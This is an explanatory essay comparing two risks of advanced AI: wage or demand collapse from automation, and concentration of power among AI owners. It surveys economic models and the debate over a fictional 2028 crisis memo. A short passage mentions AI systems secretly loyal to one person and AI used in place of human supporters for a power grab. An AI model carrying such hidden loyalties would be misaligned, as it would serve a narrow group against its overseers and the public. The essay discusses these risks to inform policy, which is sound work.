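# Economic collapse from AI automation compared with the concentration of power among AI owners

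## What are the two harms being compared?

Artificial intelligence that could do most paid work would create two risks, economic collapse and the concentration of power. Employers could stop needing workers, and pay could shrink or vanish for everyone who works for a living. The people who control the most capable AI could also gain more power than voters, courts or competitors can check. Both harms could come from the same AI systems in the same decade, and it is not obvious which is more serious.

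The distinction matters in practice because the two harms call for different laws and different specialists. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recommends better data on jobs, training programmes and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. *Extreme power concentration*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists almost entirely different measures: audits that look for AI systems secretly loyal to one person, protection for whistleblowers, and AI trained to obey the law. Wage insurance and loyalty audits would each address only one of the harms. A few measures might address both, and Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes progressive taxation among them in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

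The two harms are also studied in largely separate literatures. Economists studied how machines affect wages long before AI, and Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, observes that the labour market remains their primary concern. Professional habit may be part of the reason. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a guide for researchers, suggests that economists like to study trade-offs, so work on outright catastrophe may be hard to publish. AI safety researchers began with systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon, then took up the closely related risk of people using obedient systems to seize power. They turned to jobs late, if at all, and Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) criticise this gap in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*. Some work draws on both fields or covers both harms. *Collective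 Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) cites both political economists and safety researchers on concentration, and Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list income distribution and decision-making power as separate items among nine challenges for economists.

### An economy of $100

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do for pay, at least as well as they do it. Some authors include physical work too. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes AI that automates any human task, from technical research to making a coffee. The difference matters for wages. Knowledge workers make up only 20 to 30% of the world's workforce, according to figures cited by 80,000 Hours, though they earn much more than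 manual workers. AI that did all their work and nothing else would therefore leave most of the world's jobs in place, at least at first.

AI owners are the people who decide what the most capable AI does: controlling shareholders, company leaders and any governments that have such control. Much of that control is over compute, the computing power developers need to train and run AI. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company owns some capital, but she is not an AI owner because she has no say in what the AI does.

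The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital, which includes land, buildings, machines and company shares. 80,000 Hours estimates that the labour share is around half of income worldwide, or roughly $50 trillion a year.

Suppose a country has an income of $100, split equally between workers and owners of capital. Firms replace some of the workers with AI, and $20 moves from wages to profits, so the labour share falls from 50% to 30%. The effect on spending depends on the propensity to consume, which is the share of each extra dollar of income that a person spends rather than saves. It is usually lower for richer people. If workers adjust their spending by 90 cents for each dollar gained or lost, and owners by 40 cents, workers spend $18 less and owners spend $8 more. Households therefore buy $10 less in total, although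 the country can still produce as much as before.

That $10 is a shortfall in aggregate demand, the total spending of households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Firms may make up for it by building data centres, or the government may do so by spending more. If nobody does, businesses cut output and lay off more people.

If AI then doubles what the country produces and the labour share stays at 30%, workers receive $60 of the $200, up from $50, and owners receive $140, also up from $50. Workers as a group are better off, but owners now receive more than two dollars for every dollar of wages, where they used to receive one. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence of poverty and better evidence that economic weight has shifted to owners. Assessing poverty requires looking at the level of wages. At a labour share of 5%, workers would receive $10 of the $200, a fifth of their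 original income, in a country twice as rich.

### Economic harm: from lost jobs to worthless work

The mildest case is a painful transition in which people lose their jobs, some for years, until they retrain or new kinds of work appear and pay recovers. Tawil gives the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century as a precedent. After the mechanised loom spread, wages and employment in weaving fell sharply and many thousands of artisans lost their trade, though other industries kept hiring. Amodei expects the transition to AI to be unusually painful because AI is advancing quickly and across many kinds of mental work at once, including the similar jobs that people would normally move to. But Amodei grants that speed alone does not mean employment will never recover.

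A demand slump is a fall in output and employment because people and firms spend too little, not because the economy can produce less. Part of an interview with the economist Anton Korinek on the podcast Clearer Thinking covered the possibility that office workers might lose their incomes before the gains from AI reach everyone else. An AI boom could then cause a recession before it brings any abundance.

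Wage collapse is a lasting fall in the market value of human work to a level people cannot live on. Retraining would not help, because AI would do the new job too. Economists disagree widely about whether this would happen. Korinek and Donghyun Suh, whom Dorrell quotes, find that wages may rise forever if automation goes slowly enough, but that they collapse if machines become able to do everything people can.

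The phrase "economic collapse" obscures the difference between the last two cases. The economy shrinks in a demand slump, but under wage collapse it may be growing faster than ever, with poverty caused by how income is divided. Carvalho does describe a tail risk in which people who cannot compete with AI stop investing in skills, human productivity collapses, and GDP itself could fall. Wage collapse doesn't have to mean hunger, because a rich enough government could tax the owners and send everyone a cheque. Whether it would do so depends on politics, which is one reason the two harms are hard to separate.

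### Concentrated power: from monopoly to rule by a few

Market dominance means that one or a few companies sell most of the capable AI that others depend on, and can overcharge customers or shut out rivals. Competition authorities, courts and legislatures still have authority over these companies. 80,000 Hours estimates that no company's revenue has yet reached 1% of world output, and that Walmart's, the largest, is about 0.6%.

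Outsized political influence is a more extreme form of concentration. Amodei describes wealth so concentrated that a small group effectively controls government policy, while ordinary citizens lose their say because the economy no longer needs them. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of US GDP, which would be some $600 billion today, and that Elon Musk's fortune already exceeds that. Carvalho points out that if whole industries come to run on a few companies' systems, those companies could also cut off a disfavoured firm or even a country, with an effect much like a national strike. In this case elections and courts still work, and a determined majority might still win.

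Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes all the important decisions and others cannot remove or restrain it. It could come about through an AI-enabled power grab, in which a small group seizes control of a government or other institution by using AI in place of human supporters. 80,000 Hours distinguishes the two. Even the most powerful government doesn't make all the world's important decisions, so a group that had captured one might still be far from extreme power concentration. The distinction may matter little to people living under that government, and any estimate of the harm's size should count the national version separately. The group would be closer to extreme power concentration if it also led in an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI.

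*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that monopoly should not be assumed to lead to tyranny. In its account, concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The same standard seems fair for predictions of economic collapse. Anyone who predicts that layoffs will make wages collapse should explain why no new work would appear and, if they also predict destitution, why no government would step in.

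### Comparing like with like

Without these distinctions, the result depends on which version of each harm is chosen. Permanent rule by a few is worse than two years of high unemployment, but a monopolist who overcharges for software does less harm than a wage collapse with no public support.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Written examples defined each level. A financial loss of $100 billion or more, labelled "economic collapse", is at the top level. An authoritarian takeover with a breakdown of democratic institutions is one level lower, and only global democratic collapse or authoritarian "lock-in" reaches the top. Yet $100 billion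 is less than a tenth of 1% of annual world output, and few people would accept a dictatorship to avoid losing it.

On that scale, the experts gave "inequality and unemployment" and "power centralization" the same average chance of catastrophe by 2030, 11%, assuming that governments and companies take cost-effective precautions. This doesn't show that the harms are equally bad, because each could reach the top level in a very different way. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million that marks the top level. The two categories also overlap, because the definition of power centralization includes increased inequality.

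### Yardsticks

Standard advice in risk management, which Saeri and colleagues also cite, is to rank risks by likelihood multiplied by impact. Impact here means how many people a harm affects and how badly it hurts them.

Impact also depends on how long the harm lasts. A 20% chance of a five-year slump and a 2% chance of a fifty-year dictatorship both amount to one expected year of harm. The two risks are equally bad if a year of slump is as bad as a year of dictatorship, which is debatable.

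A harm can last a long time and still be reversible. A long slump, for example, may end as soon as a government changes its policy. 80,000 Hours gives reasons to think extreme power concentration would be harder to reverse. Strikes and uprisings lose their force when AI does the work and the fighting, an AI-run government could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler dies, and a single world power would have no foreign enemies to fear. Wage collapse is harder to classify, because wages might never recover, but transfers could restore people's incomes within months if somebody can make the government pay.

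A harm is "near-term" here if it begins within about ten years, however long it lasts. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that leading laboratories and researchers expect AI to match or exceed human thinking in virtually all fields, perhaps within the coming decade. Tawil distinguishes "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour over roughly the same period, from "the patient", who think in terms of several decades.

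The last criterion is whether one harm causes the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if the labour share shrinks and nobody redistributes, most income goes to owners of capital and land, and everyone else finds it increasingly hard to regain influence through work. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about an "intelligence curse", claiming that states and firms living on AI income will lose their reason to invest in ordinary people. If these arguments hold, lost wages cause part of the damage from concentrated power, so the benefit of preventing a wage collapse is greater than the wages saved. Concentrated power could also make the loss of wages more harmful. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* warns that people whom AI has made powerful might use that power to resist redistribution. People who lost their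 wages could then become destitute, when a more responsive government would have made the loss bearable.

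## Would wages collapse if machines could do all work?

Average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, largely because people moved to work that machines could not do. Economists have modeled what would happen if AGI left no such work. In their scenarios, wages may collapse within about three years or hold steady while the rest of the economy grows rapidly, and in a few they keep rising. In most scenarios with full automation, workers receive a shrinking share of a growing economy.

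### Displacement and new tasks

Economists usually study automation with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do. A clinic, for example, has to book appointments, read scans, write notes, choose treatments and break bad news. If software takes over the scans and notes, the people who used to do them compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes pay down. Economists call this displacement. But appointments also become cheaper, so more patients come and the clinic needs more people to choose treatments and talk to them, which is called the productivity effect. New tasks, such as auditing the software or running a screening programme that used to cost too much, may also bring workers back in, which is called reinstatement.

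Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), find that automation always lowers labour's share of income in their model, and may reduce demand for workers even while it raises productivity. New tasks always raise both the labour share and demand for workers. Using industry data, they link three decades of slower employment growth, well before chatbots arrived, to faster displacement of workers by automation, weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks, and slower productivity growth.

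Reinstatement depends on people having an advantage in the new tasks. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs only recombine small steps that people already knew how to do. Prompt engineering, for example, means deciding what output one wants, writing a request, reading and judging the result, and choosing whether to try again. AI that could do each step could do the whole job as soon as it was invented. Only the productivity effect would then offset displacement.

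### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much compute a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines can do harder tasks every year. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another.

A simple case of the model has equal amounts of labour and capital. Before any automation, output and the wage are both 1. When machines can do a quarter of the tasks, output is 1.6 and the wage is 1.44, so the labour share is 90%. The wage peaks at about 1.46 soon afterwards. By the time machines can do half the tasks, output is 2 but the wage is back at 1, so the labour share is 50%.

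Automation raises wages at first because machines produce more of everything else, which makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. Wages fall once too many people compete for too few tasks, though more capital delays that point. Labour stays scarce as long as capital per worker exceeds the automated share of tasks divided by the share that still needs people. If one unit of capital does as much as one person, that means more than 9 units per worker when machines can do 90% of tasks, and more than 99 when they can do 99%. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation, but once machines can do every task, no amount of investment can keep labour scarce.

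Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. The two that reach AGI use the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
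| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

According to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which of these outcomes occurs depends on how complex human tasks are for a machine and how fast AI improves.

Wages would collapse, but only until a worker earned no more than the capital that could do the same work. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, that is a little over a third of the initial wage. A salary of $60,000 a year would fall to about $21,000 and stay there while the economy grew by 18% a year.

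These results depend on the model's other assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, wages can start rising again after a collapse, because better technology makes people more productive too. A government could keep wages growing in the 20-year scenario by holding back automation from about year 14, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output.

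In this model, a single household owns all the capital and does all the work. Lower wages therefore never leave anyone poor, and a shortage of buyers, which other models examine, cannot arise. This makes the simulations useful for studying wages, but not for studying who would become poor.

### When compute sets the price of work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo focuses more on the economy that would follow the transition. He assumes that AI can do any work if it has enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

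Restrepo defines bottleneck work as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing. It probably includes producing food and energy, moving goods, doing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Restrepo's examples include crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and judging, and perhaps academic economics.

In the long run, AI does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people could run the power grid, for instance, the grid would fall further and further behind the rest of the economy. The price of that work would climb until it was worth spending compute on it. People may go on working alongside the AI, but employers can now get the same work by renting compute, so nobody will pay a worker more than the compute would cost:

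wage = price of compute × compute needed to replicate the worker

Supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its pay also can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to do it. Restrepo explains in an earlier draft that if the work were worth more than that compute, firms would automate it. They leave it to people because so many are available that their work is cheap.

We can estimate this roughly using Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 for a human brain, which would make a brain equivalent to 10 to 1,000 chips. IntuitionLabs found two providers renting H100s for $3.99 an hour in October 2026. The table shows the most an employer would pay for an hour of human work if chips rented at that price, a tenth of it, or double it.

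| Chips needed to match the worker | $0.40 per chip-hour | $4 per chip-hour | $8 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.40 | $4 | $8 |
| 10 | $4 | $40 | $80 |
| 1,000 | $400 | $4,000 | $8,000 |

The brain is only a loose guide, because software might need far more or far less compute for the same job. But the table shows that workers gain when compute gets more expensive and lose when software gets more efficient, and both are happening. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% by spring 2026. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, AI that costs $40 an hour would cost about $3 an hour after a year. Restrepo assumes that the compute needed for each job eventually settles at some minimum. Wages in this model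 depend on that minimum, and nobody knows what it is.

Labour's share of income can fall almost to zero without any fall in pay. Suppose a country has 100 workers and 1,000 chips, each worker does as much work as ten chips, and a chip rents for $4 an hour. Each worker then earns $40 an hour, and wages are half of the country's total income of $8,000 an hour. If the country builds up to 99,000 chips and the rent stays at $4, each worker still earns $40 an hour, but total income rises to $400,000 an hour and wages are only 1% of it.

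On Restrepo's figures, this point may be some way off. The world's computers perform about 10^21 operations a second, while 8 billion human brains perform nearly 10^26, even on the low estimate. Compute would have to double about 16 times to match the brains. It would take fewer doublings if AI could do people's jobs with much less compute than a brain uses, which seems likely given how fast costs are falling.

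### Do wages really hold up?

Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their pre-AGI level. Suppose a small group of workers left the AI economy and went back to producing things the old way. They would produce as much as they used to earn. If the AI economy paid them less than that, their leaving would raise total output. But competitive markets should already have put everyone where they produce most, so the AI economy must pay them at least their old wage.

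Restrepo's model is closer to Korinek and Suh's than the apparent contradiction suggests. Restrepo starts from an economy with no compute. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, wages after full automation are the same as they would be with no automation. Today's workers earn more than that because they work with machines that can't yet run without them. If they left to set up an economy without AI, they would have to rent buildings and equipment at prices that AI firms had bid up. People are therefore guaranteed to earn at least what they could without machines, but that may be well below what they earn now.

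Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production also needs other scarce resources, though he expects AI to help increase the supply of land and energy.

Some workers could lose heavily even if total wages rose. If a shortage of compute limits automation, AI takes over gradually and people have time to move to other work. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work almost at once. Once AI can do every task that a group of workers can do, their pay drops immediately to the cost of the compute that replaces them.

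### Does scarce compute protect jobs?

Optimists often reply that people will keep their jobs however good AI becomes, because of comparative advantage. Total production is highest when everyone does the work for which they give up the least other production, even if somebody else is better at everything. The economics blogger Noah Smith defends this view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on Noahpinion. Suppose an appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200. If the compute for the AI appointment could instead produce $2,000 of electrical engineering, using it for the appointment wastes $1,000, so it is better to use the AI for engineering and have the human doctor see the patient.

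This works only while compute is scarce. It is scarce now, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted in November 2026 that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. Epoch estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once, using the most capable models. Running around the clock, those agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees, compared with a world workforce of about 3.6 billion. But with more efficient open models, the number of agents could reach the billions.

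Smith replies that no amount of compute would be too much, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it. Recent prices support him. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that an H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since.

Even so, the human doctor is safe only as long as there is more engineering work that pays $2,000. Once an extra unit of compute would earn less in engineering than in medicine, some compute moves into medicine and the doctor has to charge less than the AI. Restrepo makes the same point about trade between countries, where comparative advantage comes from. A large enough country can make both goods and set their prices, and AI would be in that country's position. In Restrepo's model, customers would never pay a human doctor more than the AI alternative costs,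 whereas Smith imagines rich customers happily paying $2,000.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can do something useful, but not that it pays enough to live on. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it also does not determine how many jobs there would be or who would get the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* draws a comparison with horses, which people still keep largely for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

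Smith takes the comparison with horses seriously. Only AI needs compute, but people and data centres both need energy and land. If AI owners outbid everyone else for energy and land, people might be unable to afford food, no matter how scarce chips were. When he reposted the piece in 2026, Smith said it could be read as a case for limiting how much land and energy data centres can use.

Human pay could rise above the cost of compute if customers valued human involvement for its own sake. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. One of Patel's guests, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, described an experiment that casts some doubt on that assumption. People offered real money for art prints, and they offered much more for a one-off print if a human had made it. They offered much less for the human-made print when there were 500 copies. The other guest, Phil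 Trammell of Epoch AI, thought it more likely that spending on human services would stay small. He suggested that a Mongolian economist in 1400 might have expected automation to leave people spending all their money on singers, because people want only so many yurts. Instead, people invented other things to buy. Imas said economists lack the data to know how much more people would pay to keep a human involved.

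### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In the Epoch AI newsletter issue *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) put the chance of wages falling below the minimum needed to stay alive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century.

Matthew Barnett starts by treating AI as an addition to the labour supply. Suppose 60% of income goes to labour and 40% to physical capital. In the standard formula he uses, if the number of workers grew tenfold while factories and roads stayed the same, each worker would earn about 60% less. If factories and roads also grew tenfold, wages would stay at their original level. But if 10% of income goes to land, which cannot grow, and only 30% to capital, wages fall by about 21% even when labour and capital both grow tenfold. Technology would have to improve by 26% to make up for that.

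Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, even after AGI is in wide use. It can't do so forever, because productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When growth slows, the scarcity of land and energy starts to push wages down. With only human workers, wages would stop falling at subsistence level, because below that people would starve and labour would become scarce again. But AI could cost less to run than a person costs to feed, so wages could fall further.

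The argument requires AI that can do physical as well as mental work, and land or energy that stays scarce, a case in which Restrepo's guarantee does not hold. Barnett guessed the probabilities rather than deriving them from a model, and he allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He does not separate the chance that AGI arrives from the chance that wages crash if it does. His view implies that the probability of a crash within ten years is below one in three, and probably well below, because he expects the good years to come first.

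### A smaller share of a larger income

In the $100 economy, total wages rose despite a lower labour share, because output doubled. Past data offer some evidence that this happens in real economies too. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. If the actual share is above that level, workers gain from a smaller share of a larger output. Autor and Kausik estimate that it is above that level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries. They also estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share would raise the average wage by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

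These are average wages, so some workers may still lose. The result also assumes that technology or investment is shrinking the labour share. If the cause is companies' market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall. The estimates also look fragile, because the formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change that number and might reverse the sign of the effect. But *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, AI lowers the labour share if it is a fairly good substitute for workers, but it lowers wages only if it is a closer substitute than existing estimates suggest.

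None of this applies when labour's share of income is close to zero. The average wage equals that share multiplied by output per worker, so for any given ratio of capital to labour, a share of zero means a wage of zero. As the share falls towards zero, wages can stay above zero only if output per worker keeps growing without limit, as it does in Restrepo's model.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much richer through investments and government payments, even if wages fall below subsistence. They wrote it for Mechanize, a company that wants full automation as soon as possible. They calculate that the government could pay every adult more than $150,000 a year if US output and tax revenue both grew tenfold. They accept that people who own almost nothing would depend on such payments and might starve without them, but they consider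 this risk small in rich democracies.

In the country with 100 workers and 99,000 chips, $396,000 of the $400,000 earned each hour goes to whoever owns the chips. If the workers own the chips equally, each receives $4,000 an hour, almost all of it from chips. If one company owns them all, each worker receives $40, plus whatever the company gives away or the government taxes and redistributes.

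## Could an economy that produces more collapse for lack of buyers?

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household receives both wages and profits. In a real economy, most of the people who lose wages to AI don't collect the profits, so total spending could fall. Firms that can't sell what they make will produce less, however cheap AI has made production. Recent models show how this could cause a slump, but they also suggest that central banks and governments could usually prevent or shorten it.

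### A crisis set in 2028

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional memo dated June 2028 and based on an idea by co-author Alap Shah. It went viral under the title "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". Its authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and are certain that some of it won't happen.

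The scenario begins with AI agents that write software so well that companies can build programs they used to rent. Software sellers lose revenue, cut staff and spend the savings on AI. Their customers do the same, and a customer that cuts 15% of its staff also cancels 15% of its software licences, which pushes the sellers into further layoffs. One company in the memo cuts its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. Because companies spend more on AI even as they cut costs, AI suppliers in the scenario keep booming after the rest of the economy has weakened.

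In one scenario, a product manager who earned $180,000 becomes an Uber driver on $45,000. Other displaced office workers also move into service jobs and push down pay there, while those who still have office jobs save more in case they lose them. The best-paid tenth of Americans do more than half of all consumer spending, so in this scenario a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. People draw on savings at first, which hides the damage for two or three quarters. Companies that sell to consumers then lose sales and buy more AI to protect their margins.

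By the second quarter of 2027 the economy is in recession, and debt makes it worse. Private lenders had financed buyouts of software companies, assuming customers would keep renewing, and those loans start to default. Life insurers had put policyholders' savings into the same loans, so regulators make them raise capital or sell assets, and markets crash in November. House prices in San Francisco fall 11% in a year. Borrowers with excellent credit records begin to miss payments, which casts doubt on a $13 trillion mortgage market.

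When the memo ends, unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large US companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Federal tax receipts are 12% below forecast, and politicians are still arguing about whether to tax AI and send the money to displaced workers. Some of the memo's dates have passed, so readers can compare its early steps with actual jobs data.

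### Somebody has to buy the output

The trading firm Citadel Securities (2026) published a reply within days. It wrote for the professional investors it trades with, so it has a commercial interest in how they see the market. Citrini also writes for investors, though.

Citadel's most quoted argument is that productivity and measured output can't surge while total spending collapses, because GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports. This is a sound objection to Citrini's idea of "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. In the accounts, all output has a buyer, because unsold stock counts as investment by the firm that made it.

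But the accounts also balance in every recession, because output falls along with spending, and real GDP in Citrini's scenario is already shrinking by early 2027. In the $100 economy, the accounts would balance whether spending on data centres made up for the $10 shortfall in household spending or firms cut output by $10. The identity therefore can't show whether a slump will happen, which depends on whether other spending replaces the missing $10.

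Citadel expects owners to replace much of the lost spending, because they can spend their profits, reinvest them or pay them in tax. Their own consumption may add little. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a figure of 1.6 cents of extra consumption for each dollar of AI profit that reaches owners as a rise in the value of their assets. This figure is an input for testing the model, not an estimate of what has happened. If the true figure is close to that, almost all the replacement spending has to come from investment or government.

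Citadel puts current AI investment at $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP. But firms invest to sell more later. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas asks whether they would keep investing if they expected few people to be able to buy their products.

Citadel also argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take so much compute that its price would rise until people were cheaper again. In Citrini's memo, however, a $200-a-month agent does the work of the $180,000 product manager, so the agent's price could rise 75-fold before she became the cheaper option. The $200 may be far too low, but the example shows that scarce compute protects workers only if AI's cost is already fairly close to theirs.

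Finally, Citadel expects democratic governments to step in. In the $100 economy, the government could close the $10 gap by borrowing about $11 and giving it to workers, who would spend 90 cents of each dollar. If it taxed owners instead, it would have to transfer the full $20, because owners would cut their own spending by 40 cents for each dollar of tax. A modern state could afford either. In Citrini's scenario, politicians fail because they are slow and divided.

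### Do lower prices make up for lost wages?

Several economists thought Citrini had overlooked the benefits of cheaper goods. Noah Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, complains that Citrini's memo has no explicit model, so readers can't see why its economy crashes. Smith takes no position on which jobs AI will replace. He sees two "vaguely plausible" ways for an AI boom to crash the economy but considers neither likely. One is a financial crisis that begins with failing businesses.

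The memo leaves out the effect of falling prices, which Paul Krugman explains in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. If AI makes part of the economy much more productive, prices in that part fall, and everyone who still has an income can buy more. Krugman can't think of a case in which technological disruption caused an economic crisis while it was under way. Streaming wiped out video-rental shops within a few years without causing a crisis, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

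Krugman's argument depends on firms passing on their savings. Suppose a company replaces workers who earned $20, and competition forces it to cut its prices by nearly as much. Its customers, most of whom live on wages, have almost $20 more to spend on other things, and total spending hardly changes. If the company faces no competition and keeps the $20 as profit, the $10 gap opens. The same applies to the companies that supply the AI. Market dominance could therefore make a slump more likely, which is one way concentrated ownership could worsen the economic harm.

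Krugman allows an exception if the losers carry so much debt that they have to cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this, but it is the case Citrini describes. Lower prices would help little, because mortgage payments are fixed in dollars. If a family's pay and grocery prices both fall by a fifth, it can buy the same groceries, but the mortgage takes a larger share of its income. How severe Citrini's crisis would be therefore depends heavily on how much the displaced workers owe.

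The economist Tyler Cowen rejects this idea in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026). He argues that people would want to spend on remarkable new products, that prices would fall if unemployment rose, and that AI owners could not earn billions unless most people could afford to buy a lot. The last argument is weaker than it looks, because AI revenue can grow for some time while consumers have less to spend. In Citrini's example, the AI supplier's extra $15 million comes out of another company's payroll savings. But that growth can't continue forever if the companies that buy the AI depend on those consumers.

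History partly supports Citrini. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head grew but wages stagnated. This is a good precedent for workers missing out on the gains from a new technology, but not for a collapse in demand, because the economy kept growing.

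### A slump or a boom, depending on policy

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) provides the kind of explicit model that Smith found missing. In the model, workers do some tasks and capital, including AI, does the rest. Labour's share of income equals the share of tasks that workers do. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners of capital, who make up the richest tenth of the population, value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer.

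In their numerical example, the share of tasks done by capital rises from 40% to 43% over a few years. If the country starts with an income of $100, workers earn and spend $60, and owners receive $40 and spend it on consumption and new capital. Suppose that the central bank then leaves the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, where it was. The slump follows in three steps:

1. Workers still spend exactly what they earn, so owners have to buy all the rest of the output.
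2. Owners go on spending $40 in total. Their larger share of output would make them spend more, but the fall in output cancels this out, and weak sales give them no reason to invest more.
3. Output therefore shrinks until owners' 43% of it is worth $40, which happens at about $93.

Owners still receive $40, while workers receive $53 instead of $60, so workers bear the whole loss. Each firm that automated did so to cut its costs and sell more, but sales have fallen, even for some of these firms.

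If the central bank instead keeps the economy at full employment, firms invest heavily in the new technology, and output eventually rises by 10%, to $110. Workers lose at first because their share shrinks before the new capital is in place. In the end they receive 57% of the $110, or about $63, which is more than they started with. Owners receive about $47.

Inflation could complicate this policy in two ways. Automation reduces the demand for workers, so real wages have to fall at first for everyone to keep a job. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so the fall has to come through higher prices. The central bank may therefore face rising inflation and a weak job market at once, and if it fights the inflation, it adds to unemployment. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes another way inflation could rise early. Firms pay more for chips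 and energy before AI makes them more productive, while investors and consumers already spend in expectation of the gains. Inflation could then bring down share prices and put companies that borrowed to invest at risk.

The second difficulty arises after the investment boom, when workers' smaller share of income starts to hold back consumption. The central bank has to lower interest rates to keep people in work, and rates may reach zero before it has cut them enough. Economists call this a liquidity trap. Fornaro and Wolf's example ends in one, but it starts with a real return on safe bonds of only about 0.5%. A central bank that started with higher rates would have more room to cut.

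Employment subsidies help with both difficulties. If the government pays part of each wage and funds this by taxing owners, hiring costs less, which holds prices down, and workers have more to spend. In a slump the extra spending encourages firms to invest, but at full employment it pushes up interest rates, which discourages investment.

Fornaro and Wolf don't consider a slump the most likely outcome, and they leave out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery and so encourages investment. But their example casts doubt on Citadel's view that a lasting fall in demand would require, among other things, near-total replacement of human labour. In their model, a fall of three percentage points in the labour share is enough if policy doesn't respond. With Citrini's much larger fall, from 56% to 46%, the same formula gives a drop in output of about 19%. That figure assumes the central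 bank leaves real interest rates unchanged, which is hard to imagine in such a slump.

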